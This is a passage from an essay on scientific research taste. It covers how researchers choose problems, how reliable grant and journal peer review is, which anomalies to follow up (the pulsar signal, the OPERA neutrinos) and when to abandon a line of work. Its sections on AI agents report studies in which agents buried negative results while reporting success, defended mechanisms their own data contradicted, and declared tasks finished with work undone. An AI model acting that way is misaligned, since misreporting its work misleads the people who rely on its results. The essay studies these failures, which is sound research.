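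All of these procedures rely on someone's estimates. Hamming does not explain how to recognise a reasonable attack. Alon's graph works only after the researcher has placed the problems on it, and he warns that problems which look easy on paper are often hard in reality. Fischbach tells students to get comfortable with risk but leaves them to decide how much is too much. People can use the procedures to learn which questions to ask and to avoid seizing the first idea that comes along. Anyone can teach that much in words, but the answers still depend on research taste.

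Most of the evidence that the procedures work comes from the experience of people who did well. Stanford News reports that Fischbach's students value the slower process, but this doesn't show they chose better problems than they would have otherwise.

### How much a mediocre judge helps

Taste in problems can be useful even when it is often wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate problems are tractable, and that a researcher approves 70% of the tractable ones and 30% of the rest. The researcher approves 70 tractable problems and 270 others, so about 21% of the approved problems are tractable, roughly double the 10% expected from picking at random.

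The odds that a problem is tractable start at 1 to 9, and the judge's approval multiplies them by the ratio of the two approval rates, 70/30, or about 2.3. If only 1 problem in 100 were tractable, the share of approved problems that are tractable would be just 2.3%, so most would still fail. In the original example, a second judge's approval would raise the share from 21% to about 38% if the two judges were equally good and made mistakes independently. If both had learned from the same supervisor and shared every mistake, the second approval would add nothing.

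The judge also rejects 30 of the 100 tractable problems. A laboratory with time for ten projects loses little by this, because it still has plenty to choose from. A whole field that relied on the same judge would never attempt those 30, which might include the most valuable ones, since an original idea can easily look unworkable. The field also would not discover the mistake, because somebody has to work on rejected problems to measure how often the judge is wrong to reject them.

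### What scientists choose in practice

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied the choices researchers actually made in biomedical chemistry. They used almost 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database in which librarians label each article with the chemicals it concerns. They counted two chemicals as linked when both appeared in the same article, and sorted the links published each year from 1983 to 2008 into five strategies. A *jump* introduces a chemical new to the database. Each of the other four either repeats an earlier link between known chemicals or makes a new one, either within a cluster of related chemicals or between clusters.

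Repeated links made up 85.8% of the total, new links between known chemicals 12.4%, and jumps 1.8%. These shares barely changed over 25 years, even though the ratio of unexplored to known links grew from 22 to 188. Most unexplored links are surely worthless, but the fraction worth trying is unlikely to have shrunk at just the rate needed to keep the shares constant. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists are not taking full advantage of new opportunities.

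The riskier articles received more citations on average. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. Failed projects produced no article, so Foster and colleagues could not observe how often each strategy fails and instead calculated break-even success rates. To receive as many citations on average as a repeat project, a project seeking a new link must succeed at least 76% as often (8.38 / 11.00), and one seeking a new chemical at least 65% as often. They thought risky projects were unlikely to succeed this often. If so, a scientist who wants as many citations as possible should mostly choose repeat projects.

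Foster and colleagues suggest that the hope of exceptional recognition, such as a prize, could explain why scientists take more risks than citations justify. They found more jumps and more new links within clusters in articles by winners of 137 awards in biomedicine and chemistry than in the literature as a whole. But winners may also have had the money and job security to take risks that others could not, and a list of winners leaves out people who took risks and failed.

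The measure is a crude guide to taste, because it counts a bold new question about two familiar chemicals as a repeat. The break-even argument also depends on a guess about failure rates. Even so, published choices clearly reflect what scientists need for their careers as well as what they think is worth knowing. An AI model that imitated the average article would pick up the caution of people who need their next job, even though that reason for caution doesn't apply to it.

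### How well reviewers predict success

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends grant applications to panels of experts, and each application gets a percentile score, where lower is better. Researchers at Harvard and Boston University compared these scores with the later results of 137,215 projects that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among projects that the same panel judged in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten points) went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. These figures are adjusted for the applicants' publications, previous grants and institutions. Without that adjustment, the difference in citations was about 20%, so most of what the reviewers detected was not on the applicant's CV.

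The NIH panels were best at identifying outstanding work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 19% fewer articles among the most-cited 1% of their year. The scores did not appear to screen out projects that would lead to rarely cited papers. In about 1% of cases, NIH officials funded applications with scores worse than 50, and these did better than their scores suggested. The officials seem to have known something the panels missed, or at least to have chosen their exceptions well.

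Fang, Bowen and Casadevall re-analysed 102,740 of these grants, all with scores of 20 or better, but found that the scores distinguished poorly between productive and unproductive projects, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The two findings are compatible. The average grant led to 291 citations, and 15% of that is about 44, but the standard deviation between grants was 574. An advantage of 44 citations is useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but hardly noticeable to someone choosing between two.

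Both analyses leave out the projects that NIH turned down, so they cannot show whether the panels rejected better projects than they funded. The reviewers also belong to the community that does the citing, so some of their success may come from knowing what their colleagues will like.

### Why reviewers disagree

If experts share a sense of what makes a good problem, they should give the same proposal similar scores. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why do reviewers disagree?* with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. One of their measures was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals, which would be 1 if reviewers always agreed. For single reviews, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders.

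Averaging several reviews improves reliability. If a single review has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* reviews has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). By this formula, three of the funders would need 8, 9 and 14 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, but they had fewer than five on average.

Other studies mostly report similar results. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) found an inter-rater reliability of 0.26 across 23,414 ratings of proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Reviewers agree only slightly more about finished papers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) found an average of 0.34 across 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. A different measure, on which 0 is the agreement expected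 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged only 0.17.

One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports very high agreement between the experts who scored proposals to a European fellowship scheme, even before they met. This may be partly because nearly all the proposals scored well, and reviewers who give almost everything a high mark will have similar scores whether or not they can tell the proposals apart. When agreement is measured by the intraclass correlation, a narrow range of scores can instead make reviewers look worse than they are. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several low estimates came from samples restricted to the best applications, and that agreement was better across the full range.

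Researchers who hope to learn taste from specialists may find that the specialists disagree. In the Norwegian study, reviewers picked for their knowledge of the topic disagreed with each other about 15% more than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that they would agree more. Perhaps specialists notice different strengths and flaws, or belong to rival schools, but the data cannot show which.

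Hesselberg and colleagues describe several ways reviewers can come to disagree, taken from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Some reviewers are harsher than others overall. Some are harsher on one type of proposal, such as those that use statistics. The same reviewer might also give a different score on another day. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in how far scores differed from a proposal's average, so retraining or replacing a few eccentric reviewers would not help much.

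Someone who wants to copy expert taste needs to know whether disagreement between verdicts is noise or a difference in aims. A mentor's verdicts vary from day to day, so a single one may reflect the mentor's mood, and a student can reduce this noise by averaging many verdicts. But if one reviewer wants a treatment that patients can use within five years and another wants to understand how the disease works, averaging their scores would favour proposals that both find tolerable but neither would have chosen. In that case it makes more sense to learn from one of them.

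Low agreement among reviewers also limits how well someone who imitates them can appear to do. If single reviews have a reliability of 0.25, two reviewers' scores will have a correlation of about 0.25. Even a learner who had perfectly recovered everything the reviewers share would have a correlation of only 0.5, the square root of the reliability, with any one of them. A model that had learned this much about ranking proposals could therefore look mediocre when judged against any single expert's scores. To do better, it would have to learn that expert's own preferences.

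Funders could test whether reviewers disagree because of noise or because they have different aims by asking them to score the same proposals again some months later. If reviewers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is noise. Most studies have compared different reviewers rather than testing the same reviewer twice. Funders could also compare how much reviewers agree on importance with how much they agree on feasibility, since people with different aims could still agree about what will work.

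Outcome feedback can help with only part of choosing a problem. If two reviewers disagree about whether a project will work, somebody can try it and find out. But even a successful project may not change either reviewer's mind about whether the answer was worth having, so whoever is training the learner will have to decide whose aims it should adopt.

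## Deciding which anomalies to follow up

Research projects produce unexpected results. Most come from mistakes, such as a contaminated sample or a bug in the analysis. Researchers don't have time to investigate all of them, but if they ignored them all, they would miss any discovery the project wasn't looking for. The skill is guessing which results are worth following up before knowing what caused them.

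### Why scientists set most anomalies aside

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists are usually right to leave anomalies alone. In most research, which he called normal science, scientists take an accepted theory for granted and work out its details. No theory fits every measurement, so there is always some discrepancy to investigate. When a result does not fit, scientists normally suspect the experiment or the calculation before the theory.

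Kuhn's examples from the history of Newton's theory show how hard it is to judge which anomalies to follow up. Newton's calculations gave only half the observed drift in the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth, because of a mathematical mistake that Alexis Clairaut corrected in 1750, after about sixty years. Newton's figure for the speed of sound was too low because it ignored the heat that sound waves produce when they compress air. Astronomers later found that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than the theory predicted. Only this discrepancy, the smallest of the three, required a new theory, Einstein's general relativity.

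Kuhn thought no general rule explained what makes an anomaly hard to ignore, but he described some conditions that contribute. The anomaly may contradict something fundamental in the theory, or it may interfere with a practical task, as errors in predicting the planets did for people designing calendars. A long-known anomaly can also become urgent as a field develops. Chemists had long known that some metals gain weight when heated, but this troubled them much more once they began weighing things routinely and studying gases.

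This account better explains when a whole field takes up an anomaly than why one person spends a month on it. The "scruff" in Jocelyn Bell's telescope recordings contradicted no theory and delayed no practical work. She followed it up because it looked slightly wrong and kept coming from the same patch of sky.

### What molecular biologists did with surprises

In *How scientists think* (1997), the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes a year of observing scientists make these everyday decisions in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He spent the first four months finding out where new ideas came up, and settled on the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent results and the others question them. Before a meeting, he asked the presenter what the data meant and what they planned to do next. He taped the meeting, then interviewed the presenter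 again to see what had changed. The scientists often could not remember how they had arrived at an idea, so he relied on the tapes more than on interviews, notebooks or papers.

*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-wrote, analysed 12 of these meetings, four from each of three laboratories. The meetings covered 28 projects and 165 experiments, which had produced 417 results. More than half of these (223) were not what the scientists had predicted.

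The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 unexpected results, suggesting, for example, that they had incubated something at the wrong temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for only the other 27 (12%). In interviews after the meetings, they indicated that they started with the method because they knew how often methods go wrong.

The scientists still followed up 154 of the surprises by repeating the experiment, changing the method or looking at similar conditions in other experiments. The unexpected result recurred in 84 cases, and seeing it again persuaded them to take it more seriously. They now gave theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84 (61%) and blamed the method for the other 33.

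The scientists' initial doubts about unexpected results look reasonable, since 70 of the 154 they followed up did not recur. But when a result came out as predicted, they typically moved on to the next experiment, so they could easily have missed a mistake that happened to produce the expected result.

The scientists also left 69 surprises alone. The counts do not show how they chose these, and no one knows how many were real. Even an experienced researcher therefore gets feedback after following up a false anomaly, but not after ignoring a real one. Funders have the same problem with the proposals they reject.

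To test the pattern in a controlled experiment, Fugelsang and colleagues gave 32 students descriptions of a red pill. Some descriptions included a biological mechanism by which the pill could make people happy, while others gave reason to expect no direct effect. The students then saw patients' results one at a time and, after every ten, rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the pill caused happiness. Happiness was more common with the red pill than with a blue one, by 70 percentage points in the strong data and 30 in the weak data.

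The strong data raised the students' ratings by 2.03 points more than the weak data when the mechanism was plausible, but by only 1.27 points more when it was implausible. This effect of plausibility was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40. So the students, like the molecular biologists, doubted a surprising pattern at first and accepted it as the evidence accumulated. Doubting a surprise until it recurs apparently doesn't take specialist skill. But the biologists, unlike the students, also needed a sense of what could have gone wrong in a particular experiment and what to change before trying it again.

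### A real signal and a loose cable

Repeating an experiment is a limited test, because some faults recur as reliably as real effects. Bell's pulsar signal and the apparently faster-than-light neutrinos of 2011 both held up when the measurements were repeated, but only the pulsar signal also held up when checked with different equipment.

Once Bell had recorded the scruff as a series of pulses, her group made the following checks, according to Bell Burnell:

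1. Hewish came to the observatory the next day and saw the pulses for himself.
2. He went back through the recordings and found that the source kept sidereal time, meaning that it returned about four minutes earlier each day, as the stars do. Interference from people's daily routines would follow ordinary clocks, so the only people who could be causing it were other astronomers.
3. The group ruled out radar echoes, satellites and the nearby metal building.
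4. Two colleagues detected the pulses with a different telescope that had its own receivers, which ruled out a fault in Bell's equipment.
5. John Pilkington measured how much the pulses spread out across radio frequencies on their way through space. This placed the source outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.
6. Hewish timed the pulses to see whether the source was orbiting a star, as a transmitter on a planet would. He found only the effect of the Earth's own motion.
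7. Bell's second patch of scruff also turned out to be a series of pulses, 1.2 seconds apart. Two civilisations were unlikely to be signalling to the Earth in the same strange way at the same time.

The group submitted its paper after observing the source for only three hours in total. A longer recording from the same telescope would have added little, but each of these checks could have exposed a different mistake.

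OPERA was a detector beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, from a beam that the physics laboratory CERN sent 730 km through the Earth. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The physicists had more than 15,000 detections, so chance was not a plausible explanation. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, which they revised in 2012 once they had found the error, and the dated statements in CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* give the sequence of checks:

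1. The physicists spent months looking for an error before they announced anything. They measured the distance to within 20 cm, and used two separate methods to measure delays in the timing equipment.
2. In September 2011 they made the result public and asked other physicists to scrutinise it.
3. In October and November CERN sent pulses 3 nanoseconds long in place of the usual 10,500, so that the team could match each neutrino to its pulse. Twenty neutrinos still appeared to arrive early.
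4. From December the team re-measured the delay in the 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal down to OPERA's clock. It was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February they had traced the difference to a badly connected cable, and reconnecting it restored the old value.
5. They also found that the clock's oscillator ran slightly fast. This made the neutrinos look slower, and so hid part of the error from the cable.
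6. In March 2012 ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos from the short pulses had travelled at the speed of light.
7. Physicists used cosmic-ray particles that passed through OPERA and then through another detector, LVD, to find out when the fault began. With 306 such particles, *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) dates it from August 2008 to December 2011, which covers all the neutrino data.
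8. CERN sent more short pulses in May, and all four experiments at Gran Sasso measured a speed consistent with that of light.

The expensive short-pulse test ruled out a mistake about when the neutrinos left CERN. It could not reveal the error in OPERA's clock, because that clock still timed the twenty arrivals. ICARUS had a separate clock, so it needed only seven neutrinos from the same pulses to check the result. The OPERA team had measured the fibre delay to within a nanosecond, but that was before the connection went wrong.

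Most physicists suspected an error from the start. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within 2 parts in a billion, whereas OPERA's appeared to exceed it by over 20 parts in a million. The supernova neutrinos had far less energy, so the comparison did not settle the matter. CERN's research director said afterwards that the final result was what everyone had expected deep down. The anomaly was still worth pursuing because, if real, it would have overturned a basic principle of physics. An anomaly in a minor measurement might not have justified a week's work, even if it was much more likely to be real.

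### How far a check should change your mind

Suppose an anomaly has a 5% chance of being real, and that 90% of real effects and 20% of artefacts (results caused by an error) pass a check. Out of 1,000 such anomalies, 50 are real and 950 are artefacts. Of these, 45 real effects and 190 artefacts pass, so an anomaly that passes has about a 19% chance of being real (45 out of 235).

A second independent check of the same quality would pass about 40 of the 45 real effects and 38 of the 190 artefacts, so an anomaly that passes both checks has about a 52% chance of being real. An anomaly that fails the first check has about a 0.7% chance.

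The calculation is easy once you have the three starting figures, but the answer depends heavily on them:

| Initial chance of being real | Real effects that pass | Artefacts that pass | Chance after one pass | Chance after two independent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% | 52% |
| 1% | 90% | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| 20% | 90% | 20% | 53% | 84% |
| 5% | 90% | 80% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 70% | 99% |

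Two researchers who initially put the chance that an anomaly is real at 1% and 20% can see it pass the same two checks and reasonably disagree about whether to keep investigating. A check that most artefacts would also pass is nearly useless, however often the anomaly passes it. Passing one check that rules out almost all artefacts is stronger evidence than passing two ordinary ones. A second check adds nothing if any artefact that passed the first would also pass the second.

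The tacit part of the skill is setting the initial chance and finding a check that artefacts will fail. A laboratory could tally its unexpected results and what each turned out to be, and a newcomer could use the average as a starting point for the initial chance. It is harder to explain why a particular anomaly, such as Bell's scruff, deserves better odds than the average. Researchers presumably learn this by following up many anomalies. A learner who relied on published papers would be far too optimistic, because they leave out most false alarms.

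To choose a good check, a researcher has to think of the errors that could have produced the result, then find a test that would come out differently if the effect were real. This looks easier to learn by imitation, because scientists often explain at laboratory meetings why they want a particular control. A list like the one from Bell's group also gives a newcomer some idea of what to rule out, but it covers only faults that someone has already thought of. OPERA's physicists were experts in timing, and they tested many other explanations before they found the cable.

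### How AI agents handle unexpected results

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that modern reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, calculate the exact answer for updates like these when the problem determines one, and stay consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. They have difficulty when they work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools, and have to recognise for themselves that a result calls for an update.

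*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tests whether agents notice false results. Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into step-by-step investigations in which an agent proposes a topic, designs a study and receives a result. Some results were plausible but false, and the agent succeeded if it immediately asked to repeat the study. Many models did about as well as guessing (around 50%) when Cui showed them the false results on their own and asked whether the results were scientifically valid. During an investigation, they could catch even fewer. Cui suggests that agents focus so much on making progress and keeping the story coherent that they stop questioning the results.

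That may be too harsh. The agents asked to repeat false results far more often than true ones, which random guessing would not produce. This suggests that they can tell the two apart to some extent but ask for a repeat only when they are very suspicious. An agent that repeated 30% of false results and 3% of true ones, for example, would miss most of the errors, but its requests would still be quite informative. An agent might also reasonably choose to test a doubtful result with a different study instead of repeating the original.

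*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) finds that agents working on 100 research tasks often judged a result correctly and then did nothing about it. They left contradictory evidence unaddressed in 60.8% of the analyses, and in 78.1% they reported success while burying negative results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper about errors in AI-written research, cites work reporting that agents may even defend a mechanism that their own data contradict. This behavior would seem dishonest in a human researcher, but an agent may simply have learned to produce a finished report.

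*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, covering more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific areas. Some tasks required the agent to follow a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a chemical sample. A language model labelled each step in the agents' records by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief, and the team then looked at how the steps connected.

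In 68% of the records, an agent obtained evidence but did not use it. In 71%, the agent never updated a belief, and in only 26% it revised one because evidence had refuted it. Agents rarely tested one hypothesis in several independent ways (7%), the approach that persuaded Bell's group that its signal was real. They ignored evidence more often on procedural tasks (82%) than on tasks that required hypotheses (60%), but the second figure is more worrying because routine results often need no response.

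These percentages may be unreliable because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the records, was also one of the three models tested, and because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect everything that influenced its next step. The models tested by Cui and by Ríos-García and colleagues also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Developers could try to fix the problem by changing the scaffold, the software around the model. In Ríos-García and colleagues' analysis, the choice between two common scaffolds accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But neither scaffold was designed to make an agent revise its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a scaffold designed to do this. An agent that only planned its work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses,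 without ever stating a belief and updating it. Under the new protocol, the agent had to record how strongly it believed each hypothesis and tie every change to a specific piece of evidence. This makes it easy to see when an agent has ignored a result, but the agent can still record a poor initial estimate or an uninformative test.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tried giving agents examples by placing steps from an earlier successful run in their working history. One or two steps helped on a procedural task such as predicting the properties of materials. On tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only when given almost the entire solution. The researchers conclude that developers will have to train models on the reasoning itself, because a score based only on answers would reward an agent that ignored a contradictory result but still answered correctly.

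## Deciding when to abandon a line of work

Researchers seldom get proof that a line of work is a dead end. An approach that has failed for four months might succeed in the fifth. To decide whether to continue, they have to judge what they can infer about the problem from the failures and what else they could do with the time.

### A worked example

Suppose a problem has an even chance of being tractable. If it is, each month of work has a 20% chance of solving it; otherwise, no amount of work will. A solution is worth twenty months of the researcher's time.

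Suppose 500 of 1,000 problems are tractable, and researchers solve 20% of the remaining tractable ones each month. After the first month, 400 of the 900 unsolved problems are tractable, so one failed month lowers the chance that a problem is tractable from 50% to 44%. After *n* failed months, the chance is 0.8ⁿ / (1 + 0.8ⁿ).

The expected return from another month of work is the chance that the problem is tractable, times 20%, times twenty months. The researcher should continue only while that return is greater than the one month it takes.

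| Failed months so far | Chance the problem is tractable | Expected return from one more month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 44% | 1.78 |
| 2 | 39% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 34% | 1.35 |
| 4 | 29% | 1.16 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.99 |
| 6 | 21% | 0.83 |

The researcher should therefore work a fifth month and then stop. This policy is the best one available, although it gives up on about a third of the tractable problems (0.8⁵ is 33%). A researcher who stops at the right time will sometimes see a rival solve the problem soon afterwards, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was good. The five months already worked matter only for what the researcher learned about the problem.

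The stopping point comes later if the researcher learns from failures. Suppose each failed month on a tractable problem helps the researcher choose what to try next, so the monthly chance of success rises from 20% to 25%, then 30%, and so on. A sixth month is then worth working, even though the chance that the problem is tractable has fallen to 14% by then. The failure of a weak test should hardly change anyone's mind. If an afternoon's experiment would work only 5% of the time on a tractable problem, its failure lowers the chance of tractability from 50% to 49%.

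Having a better problem to move to is a reason to stop sooner, and so is having a new one with the same odds the current one had at the start. If the researcher had an endless supply of problems like the first and could switch instantly, they should switch after one failed month, because a new problem returns 2.00 and the old one 1.78. But if each new problem took a month of preparation before work could start, the researcher should give each one four months.

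### Why published successes mislead

Figures like the 20% monthly chance have to come from experience of similar problems, including the ones nobody solved. Papers are a poor source for them. Suppose 1,000 researchers each take one of the problems in the example and work on it for up to two years. About 498 succeed and publish, 162 of them after the fifth month, which is the sensible stopping point. A reader of their papers would see only successes among the people who worked past that point, because the roughly 502 who failed published nothing.

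The other 500 or so researchers have nothing to publish, not even a null result. Only about a quarter of the researchers who had failed for five months went on to succeed. Their late successes were worth about 3,200 months of work, while the researchers with intractable problems spent 9,500 months on them after the fifth month.

Memoirs and prize lectures have the same bias, so a student or model that learned from them would tend to persist too long. Experience does not reliably correct the opposite mistake of quitting too soon, because people who quit seldom find out whether another month of work would have succeeded.

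### What separates failures that lead to success

To avoid this bias, a study needs records of everyone who tried, including those who gave up. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used all 776,721 applications for the main NIH research grant from 1985 to 2015. It compared investigators who won a grant after repeated failures with those who failed and did not apply again for at least five years.

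The eventual winners and the others had failed about the same number of times in a row, so the winners had not simply tried more often. Among investigators with many failures, the two groups' first applications had also scored about equally well. But the winners took less and less time between attempts, while the others did not speed up, and this difference was visible by the second failure. The winners' scores also seemed to improve from the first application to the second, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.09). Yin and colleagues found similar patterns among start-up founders and terrorist organisations.

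They explain the difference with a model in which each attempt has many parts, such as a budget and preliminary data. For each part, the applicant either reuses the best version from the last few attempts or writes a new one. Applicants who draw on enough earlier attempts keep the good parts and improve the rest, while those who draw on too few keep losing good versions and soon stop improving, though they work no less. In the model, a small difference in how many earlier attempts applicants draw on can determine whether they improve steadily or stop improving.

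A rejected application reflects the research community's judgment and does not show that the proposed research would have failed. People with more staff may also both reapply faster and win more often. Still, the study suggests that the number of failures is a poor guide to when to stop. It is more useful to ask whether each attempt builds on the last, which also changed the stopping point in the worked example.

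### Sunk costs in drug development

A sunk cost is time or money that nobody can recover, so it is not in itself a reason to continue a project. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, tested whether drug companies treat sunk costs as a reason to continue. They assembled data on 11,228 projects that had completed an early or middle stage of clinical trials and met that stage's goals. Companies must state in advance when they expect a trial to end, so Guenzel and Liu could measure unexpected delays, which averaged nearly a year.

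Companies later dropped 31% of the projects. A one-standard-deviation increase in the delay lowered the chance of dropping a project by 4.4 percentage points. Guenzel and Liu found no significant link between delay and the number of doses tested, the drug's estimated chance of approval or its expected sales. Such a link could have meant that a delay was a good sign, for example because the company had used the time to test more doses.

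They also looked at delays caused by crowding at the trial sites, where competition for patients and staff slows a trial for reasons unrelated to the drug. These delays made companies more likely to keep projects, by a similar amount. The effect of delay was about twice as strong when the same chief executive had been in charge since the start of the trial stage (p = 0.057 for the difference), which suggests that people find it harder to drop projects they are responsible for.

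In the study, companies with delayed projects started fewer new ones, especially for other diseases. But delays also made drugs for diseases with few existing treatments more likely to reach the market. Crowded trial sites had accidentally led companies to continue some projects they would otherwise have dropped, and some of these turned out to be worthwhile. Every trial in the sample had met its goals, so the study does not show that companies kept funding drugs that had already failed.

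### The cost of changing topic

Hill and colleagues (2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers moved from their previous work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had on average. This "pivot penalty" has grown over the past five decades, and it also appeared when outside events such as the Covid-19 pandemic pushed researchers into new areas.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that changing discipline carries a penalty as early as PhD admission, before applicants have much expertise or reputation to lose. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were also less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, so part of it may come from evaluators' doubts about outsiders.

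These results give researchers a better reason to look for their next problem near their current work than to stay with a failing one. Someone at a dead end has to compare moving with staying there, not with the average career of people who had no need to move.

### When years without visible progress pay off

In 1986 the mathematician Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem, which had gone unproved for about 350 years, would follow from a conjecture about equations called elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles, a specialist in those curves, began working on the conjecture and told almost nobody. Outsiders saw no progress on it from him for seven years, until he announced a proof in 1993.

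Wiles had more to go on than they did. He had spent his career on questions closely related to the conjecture, which many mathematicians thought was out of reach. He proved intermediate results during the years when he had nothing visible to show, so those years were not like the failed months in the worked example. He also knew the work was likely to produce useful mathematics even if he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

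Wiles persisted with the problem but changed methods. He had set aside an early approach in favour of a newer one, and reviewers of his 1993 proof found a serious gap in the part that relied on the newer approach. After a year of trying to repair the gap, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, he was close to giving up. He then realised that what he had learned from the failing method would let him make the earlier one work.

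Wiles is famous because he succeeded, and mathematicians who spent seven years on a great problem without success are much harder to find. His story is a good reason not to judge someone's progress by their publications, but it does not show that spending seven years on such a problem is usually worthwhile. A learner would need to see his intermediate results to know why he kept going.

### How AI agents persist and quit

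Some AI agents stop for reasons that have little to do with the prospects of the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes one that wrote down a hypothesis and, after about 65 seconds, announced it was stopping and waited for instructions. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on helping patients with their cases, finds that 71% of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still undone. Coding agents can also carry on too long after succeeding. According to *Termination Lag* (2026), a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the agent had first fixed the problem. Some of these steps were presumably sensible checks, but in some runs the agent went on to break a correct fix.

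Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether failed work keeps agents on the wrong path. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, then asked questions that an agent could answer only by following a chain of four documents. Some agents started with a record of ten searches along a false trail. Others started with an equally long record of irrelevant searches, to separate the effect of the false trail from that of having more text to read.

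The false trail made eight of nine models 3.6 to 63.5 percentage points less likely to switch to a productive line of search. The effect was largest in Qwen3-Next, which switched in 87% of cases after the irrelevant searches but 23.5% after the false trail. The other models still switched more than 80% of the time. Whether a model was told that the earlier work was its own or someone else's made no detectable difference. The drug companies' chief executives seemed to hold on to projects they felt responsible for, but these models may just have been continuing the pattern in the text before them.

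AI agents doing longer research can give up too early and persist too long in the same project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six ways to detect a certain change in data, rejected them all within fourteen hours and then argued that no such method could exist. A researcher on the original paper called this conclusion "a huge leap".

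The agents then refused to abandon their papers. AI reviewers criticised draft after draft, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The instructions required a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. A later run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026), based on an inspection of 64 research runs, also describes agents that documented a shortfall instead of fixing it, or began writing the paper when they should have gone back to developing the method.

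*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents working on the same seven machine-learning competitions. It counted an edit as a change of direction if it altered something basic, such as the type of model or the way of checking results. People changed direction in 25% of their edits. An agent built on OpenAI's Codex did so in 9%, and MLEvolve, which develops many solutions in parallel, did so in 58%. People's scores tended to improve in the three steps after a change of direction, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. Both agents ran on the same small model, so the software around a model can lead it to change direction too rarely or too often.

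Like Wiles, the best human competitors sometimes returned to an approach they had set aside. They did so in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of these returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. People had weeks to work and the agents had twelve hours, which may explain part of the gap. Yan and colleagues suggest giving agents a searchable history of their own work. An agent would then lose less by dropping an approach, since it could pick it up again later.

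Developers can also require agents to persist. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, built a simulated research community in which a supervising agent held the others to their chosen directions for a set period. Every 50 rounds, the agents also had to reassess whether their work was worth pursuing. On one task, they rediscovered 75.8% of the findings of a paper they had not seen. Without the supervisor and the reassessments, they rediscovered 57.9%, and did especially badly on findings that required them to build on earlier results. Du and Chung ran each version three times on a single task and removed both features together, so the results do not show which helped more.

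*Agon* (2026), which describes another automated research system, attributes early quitting to a lack of motivation. The system would drop an idea after one negative result, when a bug in the code was the more likely cause. The paper also offers the more practical explanation that the model has no experience of how often first attempts fail. The model could not have learned this from published papers, but agents' logs record failed attempts, and developers could use them to estimate how much a first failure should count against an idea.

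## Recording decisions that researchers do not write down

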